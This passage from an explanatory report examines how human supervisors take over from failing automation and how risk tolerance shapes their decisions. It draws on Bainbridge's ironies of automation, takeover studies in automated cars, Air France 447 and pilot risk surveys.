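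The criticism has some force. The driver's attention would probably have prevented the death or made the crash less severe, but so would Volvo's braking, so the facts alone do not explain why the lack of one is the cause and the lack of the other a contribution. The NTSB does not assign legal blame. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, describing the collision as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

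The number of drivers each remedy covers matters more for preventing the next crash than the order of the causes. A more conscientious driver might have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, but working emergency braking would have given some protection against a lapse by any driver in the fleet.

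## Can a monitor take over when automation fails?

The safety driver in Tempe looked up about a second before the collision, far too late to work out what was happening and steer clear. Watching the road would have helped, but even attentive supervisors may struggle to diagnose a failure and take control when they have only been watching. Psychologists call this reduced ability the out-of-the-loop problem. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* divides it into a loss of manual skill and a loss of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A pilot can lose track of a flight within minutes, but the ability to fly by hand probably takes much longer to fade.

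### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic argument for expecting takeovers to go badly. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people, including handling failures that nobody foresaw. Dealing with such a failure takes manual skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state. Operators used to get all three from running the plant by hand, which automation stops them from doing.

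Most of the premises are empirical, though Bainbridge's support for them varies.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Bainbridge's support |
|---|---|---|
| Designers leave people the tasks they cannot automate | Empirical | General observation |
| Manual skill fades without use, especially the strength and timing of corrections | Empirical | Experienced operators control a plant more smoothly than novices, which shows that skill matters but not that it fades |
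| People forget knowledge they rarely use, and gain it only through practice with feedback | Empirical | An appeal to how memory works, with half-forgotten school subjects as the example |
| A picture of the plant's current state takes time to build | Empirical | Manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process |
| A failing plant needs a more skilled and less busy operator than usual | Mostly reasoning | A fault probably calls for unusual actions |
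| A person cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them | Reasoning | The computer is faster and weighs more factors |

Bainbridge concluded that automation gives operators a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. Her premises support the weaker conclusion that the task becomes harder. Whether it becomes impossible depends on how much skill has faded and how much time the operator has. Bainbridge recognised this when she advised that a manual shutdown is workable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator investigates, but that a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. She also called people "impressive problem solvers" when they are not under time pressure.

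One direct test of whether skills fade gave mixed results. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. For these pilots, the results supported Bainbridge's concern about knowledge more than her concern about manual skill.

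She also pointed out that some skills may never develop. The first supervisors of automated plants had usually run them by hand, and she thought the plants were relying on skills that later generations would not have. Refresher training may restore a faded skill fairly quickly, but someone who never learned the skill has to learn it from the beginning.

Automation can also hide the failure until little time is left. Suppose a controller holds a tank at 80°C, and the heater normally runs at half power. As dirt builds up on the heater, the controller raises the power to 60%, then 80%, then 100%, and the temperature stays at 80°C. The temperature begins to fall only when the heater is at full power and can't make up for any more dirt. An operator who has watched only the temperature then has to deal with a fault that has been growing for weeks.

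### Losing track of the situation

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the link between situation awareness and recovery from automation failure. They had people make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and varied how much control people kept. When the expert system failed and people had to decide on their own, slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Leaving people more control reduced the loss of awareness.

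Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People choosing a route themselves have to compare the options, but they can accept a recommendation without understanding why it is better. Navigation was the only task, so competing work cannot explain this result, although it could explain the result of the 1993 complacency experiment.

The experiment does not prove that low awareness caused the slow decisions. The researchers varied how much control people had, which could have affected awareness and decision speed separately. The experiment also provides little evidence about manual skill, because the outcome was decision time.

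### Does more automation make failures worse?

If passivity is the problem, automating more of a task should make recovery harder. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation is higher when a machine does more of a given stage of a task or takes over later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the result as a trade-off in which more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but harmed situation awareness and performance after a failure.

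The original analysis used rank correlations, which range from −1, when every increase in automation goes with worse performance, to 1, when every increase goes with better performance.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

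The benefit during routine operation is well supported (p < 0.001), but the evidence of harm is weaker. The analysis used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.03 for performance when automation fails and 0.049 for situation awareness. Two-tailed tests would have given about 0.06 and 0.10. Four of the 11 experiments on awareness found no effect, and two found that awareness improved. The analysis also counted some operator errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness, which blurs the difference between awareness and performance.

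Onnasch's group found a much stronger trade-off when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Across six experiments that included this change, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but the −0.90 seems to be based on only two of the six.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) instead studied licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Eight crews carried out procedures at four degrees of automation, starting with fully manual. In each scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the plant losing coolant. More automation did not measurably harm the crews' handling of the fault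 or reduce their workload. Their measured situation awareness rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the automated procedure system did not. An aid that still works might well help people to handle a fault elsewhere.
- The awareness questionnaire asked how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
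- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure performance.

In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion. They answered the objection about sample size by adding data from two more scenarios, and still found no significant effect on response time or task performance (p = 0.78 and 0.70). In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they returned to what counts as a failure, using three aviation incidents to argue that researchers often define it too narrowly. An automated system can work as programmed and still mislead the crew if a sensor sends it bad data. In the nuclear experiment, the stuck valve stopped the automated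 procedure from continuing. Endsley, who otherwise sided with Wickens, accepted this as a realistic kind of automation failure.

The objections about the missing routine measure and the questionnaire are harder to answer. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is therefore good evidence that automation does not always make faults harder for professionals to handle, but weak evidence that it improves their awareness. It also provides little evidence about aids that give wrong advice. Jamieson and Skraaning have argued elsewhere that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one may not predict behaviour in the other. If that is right, results from one sort of valve failure in one plant are also a poor guide to other complex systems.

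Accident records show that experienced operators do have this kind of trouble. Endsley classified 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation and judged that 58% included out-of-the-loop or awareness problems. But the list leaves out failures that crews handled well, so it cannot show how often takeovers go wrong or whether more automation makes that more likely.

### Three seconds on a motorway

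The time pressure is easy to calculate for cars. In this example, a car is driving itself at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a warning sounds because a stationary vehicle is blocking the lane. The driver has been looking at the dashboard. The times below are invented, but their total of three seconds is plausible for a takeover.

| Step | What the driver does | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Registers the warning | 0.4 s | 12 m |
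| Looking | Moves their eyes to the road | 0.6 s | 18 m |
| Understanding | Sees that the vehicle ahead is not moving | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| Deciding | Chooses to brake instead of changing lane | 0.4 s | 12 m |
| Acting | Moves a foot to the brake and presses | 0.6 s | 18 m |
| Total | | 3.0 s | 90 m |

The car covers 90 m before it starts to slow down. Braking hard, at 7 m/s², it needs another 64 m to stop (30² ÷ (2 × 7)), so the driver just avoids a vehicle 154 m away. If the driver takes two seconds longer to understand the situation, the car travels 150 m before braking and hits the vehicle at about 29 m/s, almost its original speed.

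These steps can overlap, since a driver may start braking before fully understanding the scene. That often helps when the hazard is straight ahead, but it is riskier when the right response is less obvious, for instance if another car is close behind.

Many partly automated cars check that the driver is holding the wheel. Holding it can shorten the last step if the driver needs to steer, but it is little evidence of the other four. A sensor that measures touch or a slight turning force gives the same reading whether the driver has seen the stationary vehicle, has mistaken it for a moving one, or is thinking about something else.

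Monitoring the driver's eyes as well does not ensure that the driver will take over. In a test-track experiment that Trent Victor and colleagues reported in 2018, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour, until it met an obstacle that it would not avoid. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 still drove into the obstacle while looking at it. The researchers concluded that drivers also have to understand that they need to intervene.

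### How quickly and how well do drivers take over?

Takeover time is usually the time between the car's request for help and the driver's first action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that average times in different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. A car moving at 30 m/s travels about 82 m in that time. The review also describes 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, with averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

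A designer could not safely give every driver 2.72 seconds, because many would need longer. In one experiment without an emergency, takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, but some drivers may have waited simply because they could. The longest times therefore do not prove that people cannot respond faster.

Takeover time is also a poor guide to what the driver does next. Someone who grabs the wheel at once and swerves into another lane has taken over quickly but badly. Researchers therefore measure how sharply drivers brake and steer, and how close they come to a crash. One measure of closeness is time-to-collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 40 m behind another and travelling 10 m/s faster, the time-to-collision is four seconds.

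*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of partly automated cars on real roads. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, time-to-collision fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

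This does not mean that the drivers handled the approach worse than the automation would have, because the margin can keep shrinking even when the driver is doing everything right. If the other car keeps a steady speed, the time-to-collision starts to rise only when braking exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap, which in the example above is 10² ÷ 40, or 2.5 m/s². The finding does show that the danger does not end when the driver takes control, so a car that switched off its collision protection at that moment would remove it when it might still be needed.

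Wang and Zhou's data also show that real takeovers often differ from those in experiments. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, drivers had begun to act before the system switched off. Takeovers were more likely when the car approached the one ahead more aggressively than a model of human braking predicted. Many of these drivers had probably seen the problem and disagreed with what the car was doing. Drivers who never noticed a problem do not appear in the data, so the study probably overestimates how well people respond when they have stopped paying attention.

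Driving experience seems to help people take over. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), the total distance people had driven predicted their minimum time-to-collision better than their own rating of their takeover skill did. Drivers who used assistance systems less often also tended to keep larger margins. Frequent users may have lost practice, or different kinds of drivers may choose to use these systems. The drivers with larger margins also trusted the automation more.

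### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In its 2012 final report, the French accident investigation agency, the BEA, found that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit.

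| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within seconds | A co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| About 45 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute | The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet and is stalling |
| About 1 minute 35 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the ocean |

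A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall, but the co-pilot kept raising it for most of the descent. According to the BEA, the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and never recognised the stall. The investigators thought surprise at the disconnection had contributed to the co-pilot's first movements. In terms of the steps in the motorway example, somebody noticed and acted almost immediately, and had a hand on the controls throughout, but the crew did not understand what was happening even though they had minutes to work it out.

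The cues were also confusing. The stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, because the system treated the data as invalid, even though the aircraft was still deep in a stall. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the measured airspeed rose enough to restart the warning, so the correct action could look like a mistake. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on how well such systems show the crew what the automation is doing, including when every component works as designed. The stall warning is a good example, although the crew had also failed to respond when it sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

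The investigators found that the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in flying by hand or in using the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The broader claim that years of automation had eroded the pilots' basic flying ability comes from commentators. One of the best known is William Langewiesche, a writer and former professional pilot, who argued in *Vanity Fair* in 2014 that automation makes crises rarer but leaves pilots less able to cope with them.

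The evidence from the crash fits Langewiesche's view but does not prove it, because nobody had measured how well the co-pilots could handle this situation earlier in their careers. Airline pilots rarely fly by hand at cruising altitude, so the co-pilots may never have learned this skill. That would fit Bainbridge's warning about later generations better than her claim that unused skills fade.

The outcome was not inevitable either. The BEA examined more than a dozen earlier cases in which similar aircraft lost reliable airspeed readings at high altitude, and the crews kept control in all of them. Some of those episodes were probably easier, with shorter interruptions or calmer weather, but they show that pilots used to automation can sometimes take over from it suddenly.

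## How could risk tolerance change a supervisor's decisions?

Two supervisors who are equally alert and skilled may still respond differently to the same warning if they differ in risk tolerance. *Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance in Aircraft Pilots* (Hunter, 2002), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines risk tolerance as the amount of risk a person is willing to accept in pursuit of a goal. Several other factors can look like risk tolerance to an observer, and they call for different remedies.

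### Seeing a danger and accepting it

Suppose Dana and Lee each supervise an automated chemical plant and see the same high-pressure warning. Both keep their plants running. Dana thinks the warning is almost certainly a sensor glitch. Lee thinks it could well be a leak, but accepts the danger in order to finish the batch. Dana's decision comes from risk perception, a judgement of how much risk a situation holds, while Lee's comes from risk tolerance. Figures on how often such warnings are real might change Dana's decision, but they probably wouldn't change Lee's, because Lee already has a fair idea of them.

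According to *Assessing Willingness to Engage in Risky Driving Behaviour Using Naturalistic Driving Footage*, some young drivers underrate the danger of speeding, while others rate a behaviour as high-risk and do it anyway. Underrating a risk and accepting it can also reinforce each other, since a driver who takes a risk without consequences may come to see it as smaller and more acceptable.

Hunter treats risk perception as mainly a mental skill and risk tolerance as a personality trait, though one that varies with the goal. In a survey Hunter cites, pilots said they would take more risks to get home for Thanksgiving or Christmas than to fly medicine to a remote village.

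Other explanations are possible for a supervisor who leaves the warning alone:

| Concept | Meaning | Why the supervisor might keep the plant running |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | Willingness to accept risk for a goal | Finishing the batch seems worth the danger |
| Risk perception | Judgement of how much risk there is | A leak seems unlikely or minor |
| Overconfidence | Overrating one's own ability | The supervisor expects to contain any leak |
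| Trust in automation | Expecting the machine to do its job | The relief valve should open by itself |
| Sensation seeking | Desire for intense or novel experience, and readiness to take risks for it | Running close to the limit is exciting |
| The organisation's risk limit | The risk that the employer permits | The rules allow the plant to keep running |

Overconfidence and trust affect decisions mainly by making the danger look smaller, so they resemble Dana's mistake more than Lee's choice. Hunter counts an accurate view of one's own ability as part of risk perception, because the same cloud is far more dangerous to a pilot who cannot fly on instruments. Sensation seeking differs from risk tolerance because a sensation seeker is drawn partly to the risky activity itself, whereas Lee would prefer a safe way to finish the batch.

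These distinctions can affect predictions of risk-taking. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (Asp, Abed and Millroth, 2026) surveyed 760 people about how often they took various everyday risks. Sensation seeking and impulsivity (acting without forethought) both predicted how often people took these risks. General attitude to risk did not improve the predictions once the model included these traits and attitudes to particular kinds of risk, such as health risks.

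### How likely must a fault be before it is worth intervening?

A supervisor who sees a warning can make two mistakes: shutting down a healthy plant (a false alarm) or running a faulty one (a miss). Let p be the probability of a fault, and let C stand for the cost of each mistake. Shutting down has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and carrying on has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Shutting down is therefore cheaper when

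p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a needless shutdown costs $1,000 and a missed fault costs $99,000, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. One simple way to represent Lee's greater risk tolerance is to count the loss from a missed fault at half its real size. Lee's threshold is then 1/(1 + 49.5), or about 2%.

Now suppose that 1.5% of warnings like this one are real, and that Dana thinks the figure is half that.

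| Supervisor | Believed chance of a fault | Loss as the supervisor counts it | Expected cost of carrying on | Expected cost of shutting down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and neutral | 1.5% | $99,000 | $1,485 | $985 |
| Dana | 0.75% | $99,000 | $743 | $993 |
| Lee | 1.5% | $49,500 | $743 | $985 |

Dana and Lee both carry on when they should shut down, and both see the same low cost in doing so. Someone who saw the risk accurately but hated interruptions enough to count a needless shutdown as a $2,000 cost would also have a threshold of about 2%. A manager therefore cannot infer from late intervention alone that a supervisor is risk-tolerant. Lee might even have an ordinary attitude to risk but care less about this loss because the company pays for it.

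The calculation also assumes that Lee discounts only the loss from a missed fault. That makes sense if a needless shutdown takes a predictable amount of time and money. But if shutting down is dangerous, a risk-tolerant person may discount that danger too. Someone who counted both losses at half their size would have a threshold of 0.5/(0.5 + 49.5), which is 1% again. Risk tolerance should therefore delay interventions most when waiting is risky and intervening is safe but inconvenient.

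### The price of caution

In signal detection terms, Lee has a stricter criterion than a neutral supervisor but the same sensitivity. The expected cost is lowest if the supervisor responds whenever the evidence is at least β times as likely under a fault as under normal operation, where

β = odds against a fault × C(false alarm) / C(miss)

If one reading in 100 shows a fault, the odds against a fault are 99 to 1. A neutral supervisor's β is then 99 × 1/99, or 1, and Lee's is 99 × 1/49.5, or 2. With the bell curves from the first section, the criterion c equals ln(β)/d′. If d′ is 2, c is 0 for the neutral supervisor and about 0.35 for Lee. The table shows the results for 10,000 readings, 100 of which show a fault, and adds a cautious supervisor who counts the loss as twice its real size.

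| Loss counted at | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faults missed | Needless shutdowns | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2% | 74% | 9% | 26 | 882 | $3.42 million |
| Full size | 1% | 84% | 16% | 16 | 1,571 | $3.14 million |
| Double | 0.5% | 91% | 26% | 9 | 2,541 | $3.42 million |

The cautious supervisor catches about seven more faults than the neutral one but orders 970 more needless shutdowns. With these numbers, being too cautious and being too tolerant cost the same, about 9% more than the minimum. The two costs would differ if they excluded injuries, or if frequent shutdowns led everyone to ignore the alarm.

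Halving the loss is a large difference in attitude, but it lowers the hit rate by only ten percentage points. A neutral supervisor who ignored a fifth of all readings would do worse, with a hit rate of 67%. Attitude would also matter less if the evidence were clearer. If d′ were 4 instead of 2, Lee would catch about 97% of faults and the neutral supervisor 98%.

### Four possible routes

Risk tolerance could also affect what a supervisor does before any warning appears. The following are hypotheses, and a person's tolerance might work through some of them and not others:

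- Checking: A tolerant supervisor may check less often. If the warehouse clerk in the earlier example counted the loss at half its size, checking would seem worthwhile only when more than one order in 200 was wrong, instead of one in 400.
- Intervening: A tolerant supervisor may wait for stronger evidence of a fault, unless intervening feels like the bigger gamble.
- Side activity: A tolerant supervisor may let a phone or paperwork take more attention, accepting a little more danger in return. The Tempe driver's streaming fits this route, but it fits an underestimate of the danger equally well.
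- Following procedures: A tolerant supervisor may skip a checklist or exceed a limit when the saving seems worth it.

Small effects could add up. If Lee also looked at a fifth fewer readings than the neutral supervisor, Lee's hit rate would fall from 74% to 59%.

Evidence is mixed on whether risk tolerance affects checking. Wang and Liao (2021), in *Re-Thinking the Mediating Role of Emotional Valence and Arousal between Personal Factors*, tracked the eye movements of 70 construction workers as each looked for hazards in 120 photographs. Risk tolerance had no significant direct effect on how much attention the workers paid to safety, but it was related to their emotional state, which predicted attention. However, looking for hazards was their only task, so they had little to gain by looking elsewhere. Wang and Liao also cite a study by Ji and colleagues in which pilots with higher risk tolerance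 had more trouble concentrating on safety and operated less safely.

The closest evidence on procedures comes from another report for the Federal Aviation Administration, *Pilots’ Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance Using Graphical Risk-Proxy Gradients* (Knecht and Frazier, 2015). Thirty pilots drew six flight paths across colour-coded maps that showed the chance of serious damage to the aircraft. They generally chose shorter, riskier paths when fuel cost and time pressure were greater. In more than half the flights, they appeared to accept more risk than national policy goals allowed. But many pilots found the risk figures confusing, so some may have exceeded the limit unintentionally.

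### What if automation makes a system feel safer?

The most influential theories of how people adjust to risk come from research on driving. Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis theory holds that people aim for a certain level of risk, much as a thermostat aims for a certain temperature. Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala's zero-risk theory holds that experienced drivers usually feel no risk at all. Ray Fuller's threat-avoidance theory focuses on what drivers learn from the consequences of their actions. Each theory suggests what might happen when a machine becomes more reliable, although none is specifically about supervising automation.

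| Theory | What guides behaviour | Likely effect of automation that feels safer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk homeostasis | The gap between perceived risk and the level a person accepts | The supervisor checks less until the risk returns to its old level |
| Zero-risk | Habit and other motives, until a situation becomes frightening | Fear rarely interrupts the supervisor, so safety margins shrink, but not by any fixed amount |
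| Threat avoidance | Learned warning signs, rewards and punishments | The supervisor stops checking if skipped checks save effort and nothing bad follows |

Risk homeostasis makes the most precise prediction. Suppose an automated system fails once every 1,000 hours and its supervisor misses 20% of the failures, so that one failure in 5,000 hours goes unnoticed. If engineers halve the failure rate, strict homeostasis predicts that the supervisor will relax until they miss 40% of failures. One failure would still go unnoticed every 5,000 hours, so the more reliable system would be no safer.

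This applies only to improvements that people can notice. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the example that better brakes encourage people to drive faster but shatterproof windscreens do not. Similarly, a supervisor might relax when false alarms become less frequent but not when engineers install a backup that the supervisor never sees.

Hunter cites a 1988 review by Frank McKenna that found little evidence for risk homeostasis, the idea that people fully offset added safety by taking more risk. Risk compensation, an older and weaker idea, holds that they offset at least some of it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety standards had not reduced deaths overall because people drove more intensively. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention that reviews the history of risk compensation, reports that later work showed his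 results to be wrong.

It is more plausible that some people partly compensate for safety systems by taking more risks. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* used a year of national records from Israel and found more speeding tickets for cars with certain safety systems. When the researchers used parking tickets to identify drivers prone to breaking rules, the link appeared only among those drivers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone adjusts their behavior to keep risk constant. The link may not show compensation at all, since people who buy safety systems may already drive differently.

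Homeostasis can also be hard to disprove. If accidents fall after a safety measure, the theory's defenders can say that people's target level of risk must have fallen too. John Michon pointed out in the 1980s that this explanation is circular unless someone measures the target independently. *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour* (Lewis-Evans, 2012) describes this criticism and Thomas Ranney's broader complaint that all three theories were too vague about their mechanisms to produce many testable predictions.

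Lewis-Evans varied drivers' speed and following distance in a simulator to compare theories in which drivers monitor risk continuously with theories, including zero-risk, in which they react only past a threshold. The experiments did not test Wilde's theory directly. According to the University of Groningen's 2012 summary, the results challenged the idea that drivers constantly assess risk or deliberately take it. Drivers seemed to act mostly out of habit.

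Zero-risk theory is consistent with this, and with how rarely ordinary drivers crash. *Traffic Safety* (2004), on the website Science Serving Society, describes an average driver who has one crash every ten years. The chance of at least one crash over a 60-year driving career is more than 99.7%, yet years of uneventful trips make the same driving feel safe. Summala and Näätänen warn in *The zero-risk theory and overtaking decisions* that experience raises drivers' threshold for fear, so they leave margins that are too short.

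"Zero risk" is too strong if taken literally. Hunter asked pilots to rate the risk of written scenarios from 1 to 100, and they rated routine flights at about 29 on average when someone else was flying and 42 when they imagined flying themselves. This is only modest evidence against the theory, because a pilot may acknowledge a risk on a questionnaire without feeling it in the cockpit.

Threat avoidance fits the 1993 complacency experiment fairly well, since people monitored better when the automation's reliability varied. In *Predicting what a driver will do*, Fuller says that safe driving involves learning how situations, actions and consequences are related. Some drivers recognise a serious danger and do not avoid it, which is the main evidence against a simple version of the theory. Fuller allows for this by saying that rewards also matter, but this makes the theory hard to refute, because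 any risk someone takes can be explained by an unseen reward.

### Why measures of risk tolerance disagree

Researchers usually measure attitudes to risk in one of three ways. In questionnaires, people say how willing they are to take risks, either in general or in areas such as health and money. In gambles, they choose between lotteries or play a game in which they could earn more or lose everything by continuing. In scenario tests, they rate a situation or say what they would do in it.

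Scenario tests can fail to separate risk tolerance from risk perception. *Behind the Wheel of a Truck Simulator* describes the Vienna Risk-Taking Test, which shows people 24 traffic situations twice each. On the second viewing, they press a key at the point where they would no longer carry out a manoeuvre such as overtaking. Someone who presses late may accept more danger, like Lee, or may not have noticed it, like Dana. Hunter tried to avoid this problem by measuring pilots' risk perception and risk tolerance in separate exercises.

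In one of Hunter's risk tolerance exercises, pilots chose from ten aircraft, one of which was supposedly defective. Each safe flight added to their score, and they could stop at any time, but choosing the defective aircraft lost them all the points from that round. If each flight is worth one point, a pilot who plans to stop after k flights can expect k × (10 − k)/10 points, which is highest when k is 5. The pilots averaged 4.8 flights on the last two rounds. Some may have decided when to stop based on their taste for risk, but others may have calculated which number of flights would give the highest expected score.

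Hunter's other two exercises involved flying between thunderstorms and through a mountain pass in worsening weather. Scores on these two exercises correlated at about 0.49 once both were scored in the same direction. Scores on the aircraft gamble correlated at only about 0.2 with either. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.5 as the minimum correlation for two tests meant to measure the same thing.

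Agreement is usually worse between different kinds of test. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. The average correlation between questionnaires and behavioural tests, most of them gambles, was 0.06. If the scores follow bell curves, someone in the top half on a questionnaire has about a 52% chance of being in the top half on a behavioural test. The average correlation between the behavioural tests themselves was only 0.08.

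In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across 358 measures, with an average correlation of 0.17. They estimated the reliability of questionnaires at 0.61 and of gambles at 0.25, where 1 would mean no random error. Even if a questionnaire and a gamble measured the same trait, random error would limit their correlation to the square root of 0.61 × 0.25, or 0.39. The actual average correlation between questionnaires and gambles was about 0.1 or less, so random error explains only part of the disagreement.

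The tests may also measure different things. Someone who is bad with probabilities may choose a risky lottery by mistake. People can treat gains and losses differently. In *Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses*, participants avoided risk on average when they could win money but were close to neutral when they could lose it. A lottery with prizes may therefore poorly predict the decisions of a supervisor who mostly tries to prevent losses.

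Risk tolerance may still be a real trait. Frey and colleagues found a general factor behind people's questionnaire answers that also helped explain activities they reported, such as smoking. The factor was highly stable in 109 people who repeated the tests after six months. Some of that stability could come from a settled self-image, since people reported their own attitudes and activities.

VoxEU's *Risk attitudes are context specific* advises researchers to choose a test that resembles the decision they are studying, and ideally to use at least two. To test supervisors, a researcher could show them warnings, state the chance that each one is real, and find how high that chance must be before each person intervenes. Stating the chances would reduce the effect of Dana's kind of mistake, and realistic penalties for misses and false alarms would make the result more relevant to the job than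 a lottery score.

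## Do risk-tolerant operators have more accidents?

Researchers have looked for a link between risk tolerance and accidents mostly in pilots, and the results conflict. Accidents are too rare to compare across a few hundred people, so each study has measured something else, such as hazardous events that pilots remember or decisions they make in a flight simulator.

### Hunter's online survey

In early 2001, Hunter recruited pilots through a US government website that offered self-assessment exercises and training. About 2,400 people visited the site during the study, and 402 completed everything.

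The pilots played the three risk tolerance games described in the last section: the aircraft gamble, the mountain pass and the gap between thunderstorms. They also rated how dangerous various situations would be for another pilot and for themselves. Their average ratings of their own risk ranged from 18 out of 100 for riding in a lift to 76 for starting an aircraft by turning its propeller by hand. Finally, they said how often in the previous two years they had experienced each of ten events, such as running low on fuel or stalling by accident. Only 4% reported an accident, so Hunter used the total number of events as a substitute for accidents.

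| Measure | Correlation with hazardous events |
|---|---|
| Total flying hours | 0.37 |
| Perceived risk of bad weather to oneself | −0.20 |
| Perceived risk of bad weather to another pilot | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Risk tolerance, aircraft gamble | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Risk tolerance, thunderstorms (reversed, so that higher means more tolerant) | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Risk tolerance, mountain pass | −0.04 (not significant) |

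Pilots who saw less danger in bad weather had somewhat more hazardous events, but part of the reason is that they flew more. When Hunter held flying time and everyday risk perception constant, the correlation shrank from −0.20 to −0.12. If both measures followed bell curves, a pilot who rated the weather as less dangerous than average would then have about a 54% chance of having more events than average. The events might also have lowered the pilots' ratings of danger, since a pilot who has come through several storms unharmed may start to see storms as less dangerous.

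The sample was large enough to make the null result for risk tolerance informative. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.1 on either side of each estimate, so correlations much above 0.12 are unlikely for these games and this list of events.

The list is a questionable measure of danger, however. More than half of the events pilots reported were precautionary landings at an airport or diversions because of bad weather, which are often the careful choice. A risk-tolerant pilot might have fewer of these and more of the others, so the differences could cancel out. The games may also have measured risk tolerance badly. Hunter acknowledges that nobody playing them was in danger and that some pilots did not care about the prizes meant to motivate them.

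The pilots were also self-selected, and people who visit a safety training website may be unusually careful. Airline-qualified pilots made up 4% of those who finished the survey, compared with 22% of US pilots. Pilots who had died in accidents could not take part, so the survey cannot show whether risk tolerance contributes to fatal accidents. Their absence probably changed the correlations very little, because deaths are rare.

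Hunter found a small link between one measure of risk perception and the events pilots remembered, but no link for three doubtful measures of risk tolerance. Hunter concluded that misjudging risk, rather than tolerating it, exposes pilots to hazards, and called this encouraging because skills are easier to change than personality. But these results are not enough to rule out risk tolerance as a cause of accidents.

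Military studies that Hunter cites also give reason to question the assumption that risk-taking harms performance. In two US Navy samples, students who took more risks in a version of the aircraft gamble were somewhat more likely to pass flight training. A study of 883 Air Force trainees found no such link. Passing flight training does not show that someone will fly safely, but without better evidence it would be strange to screen out a trait that may help people become pilots.

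### Turning back from bad weather

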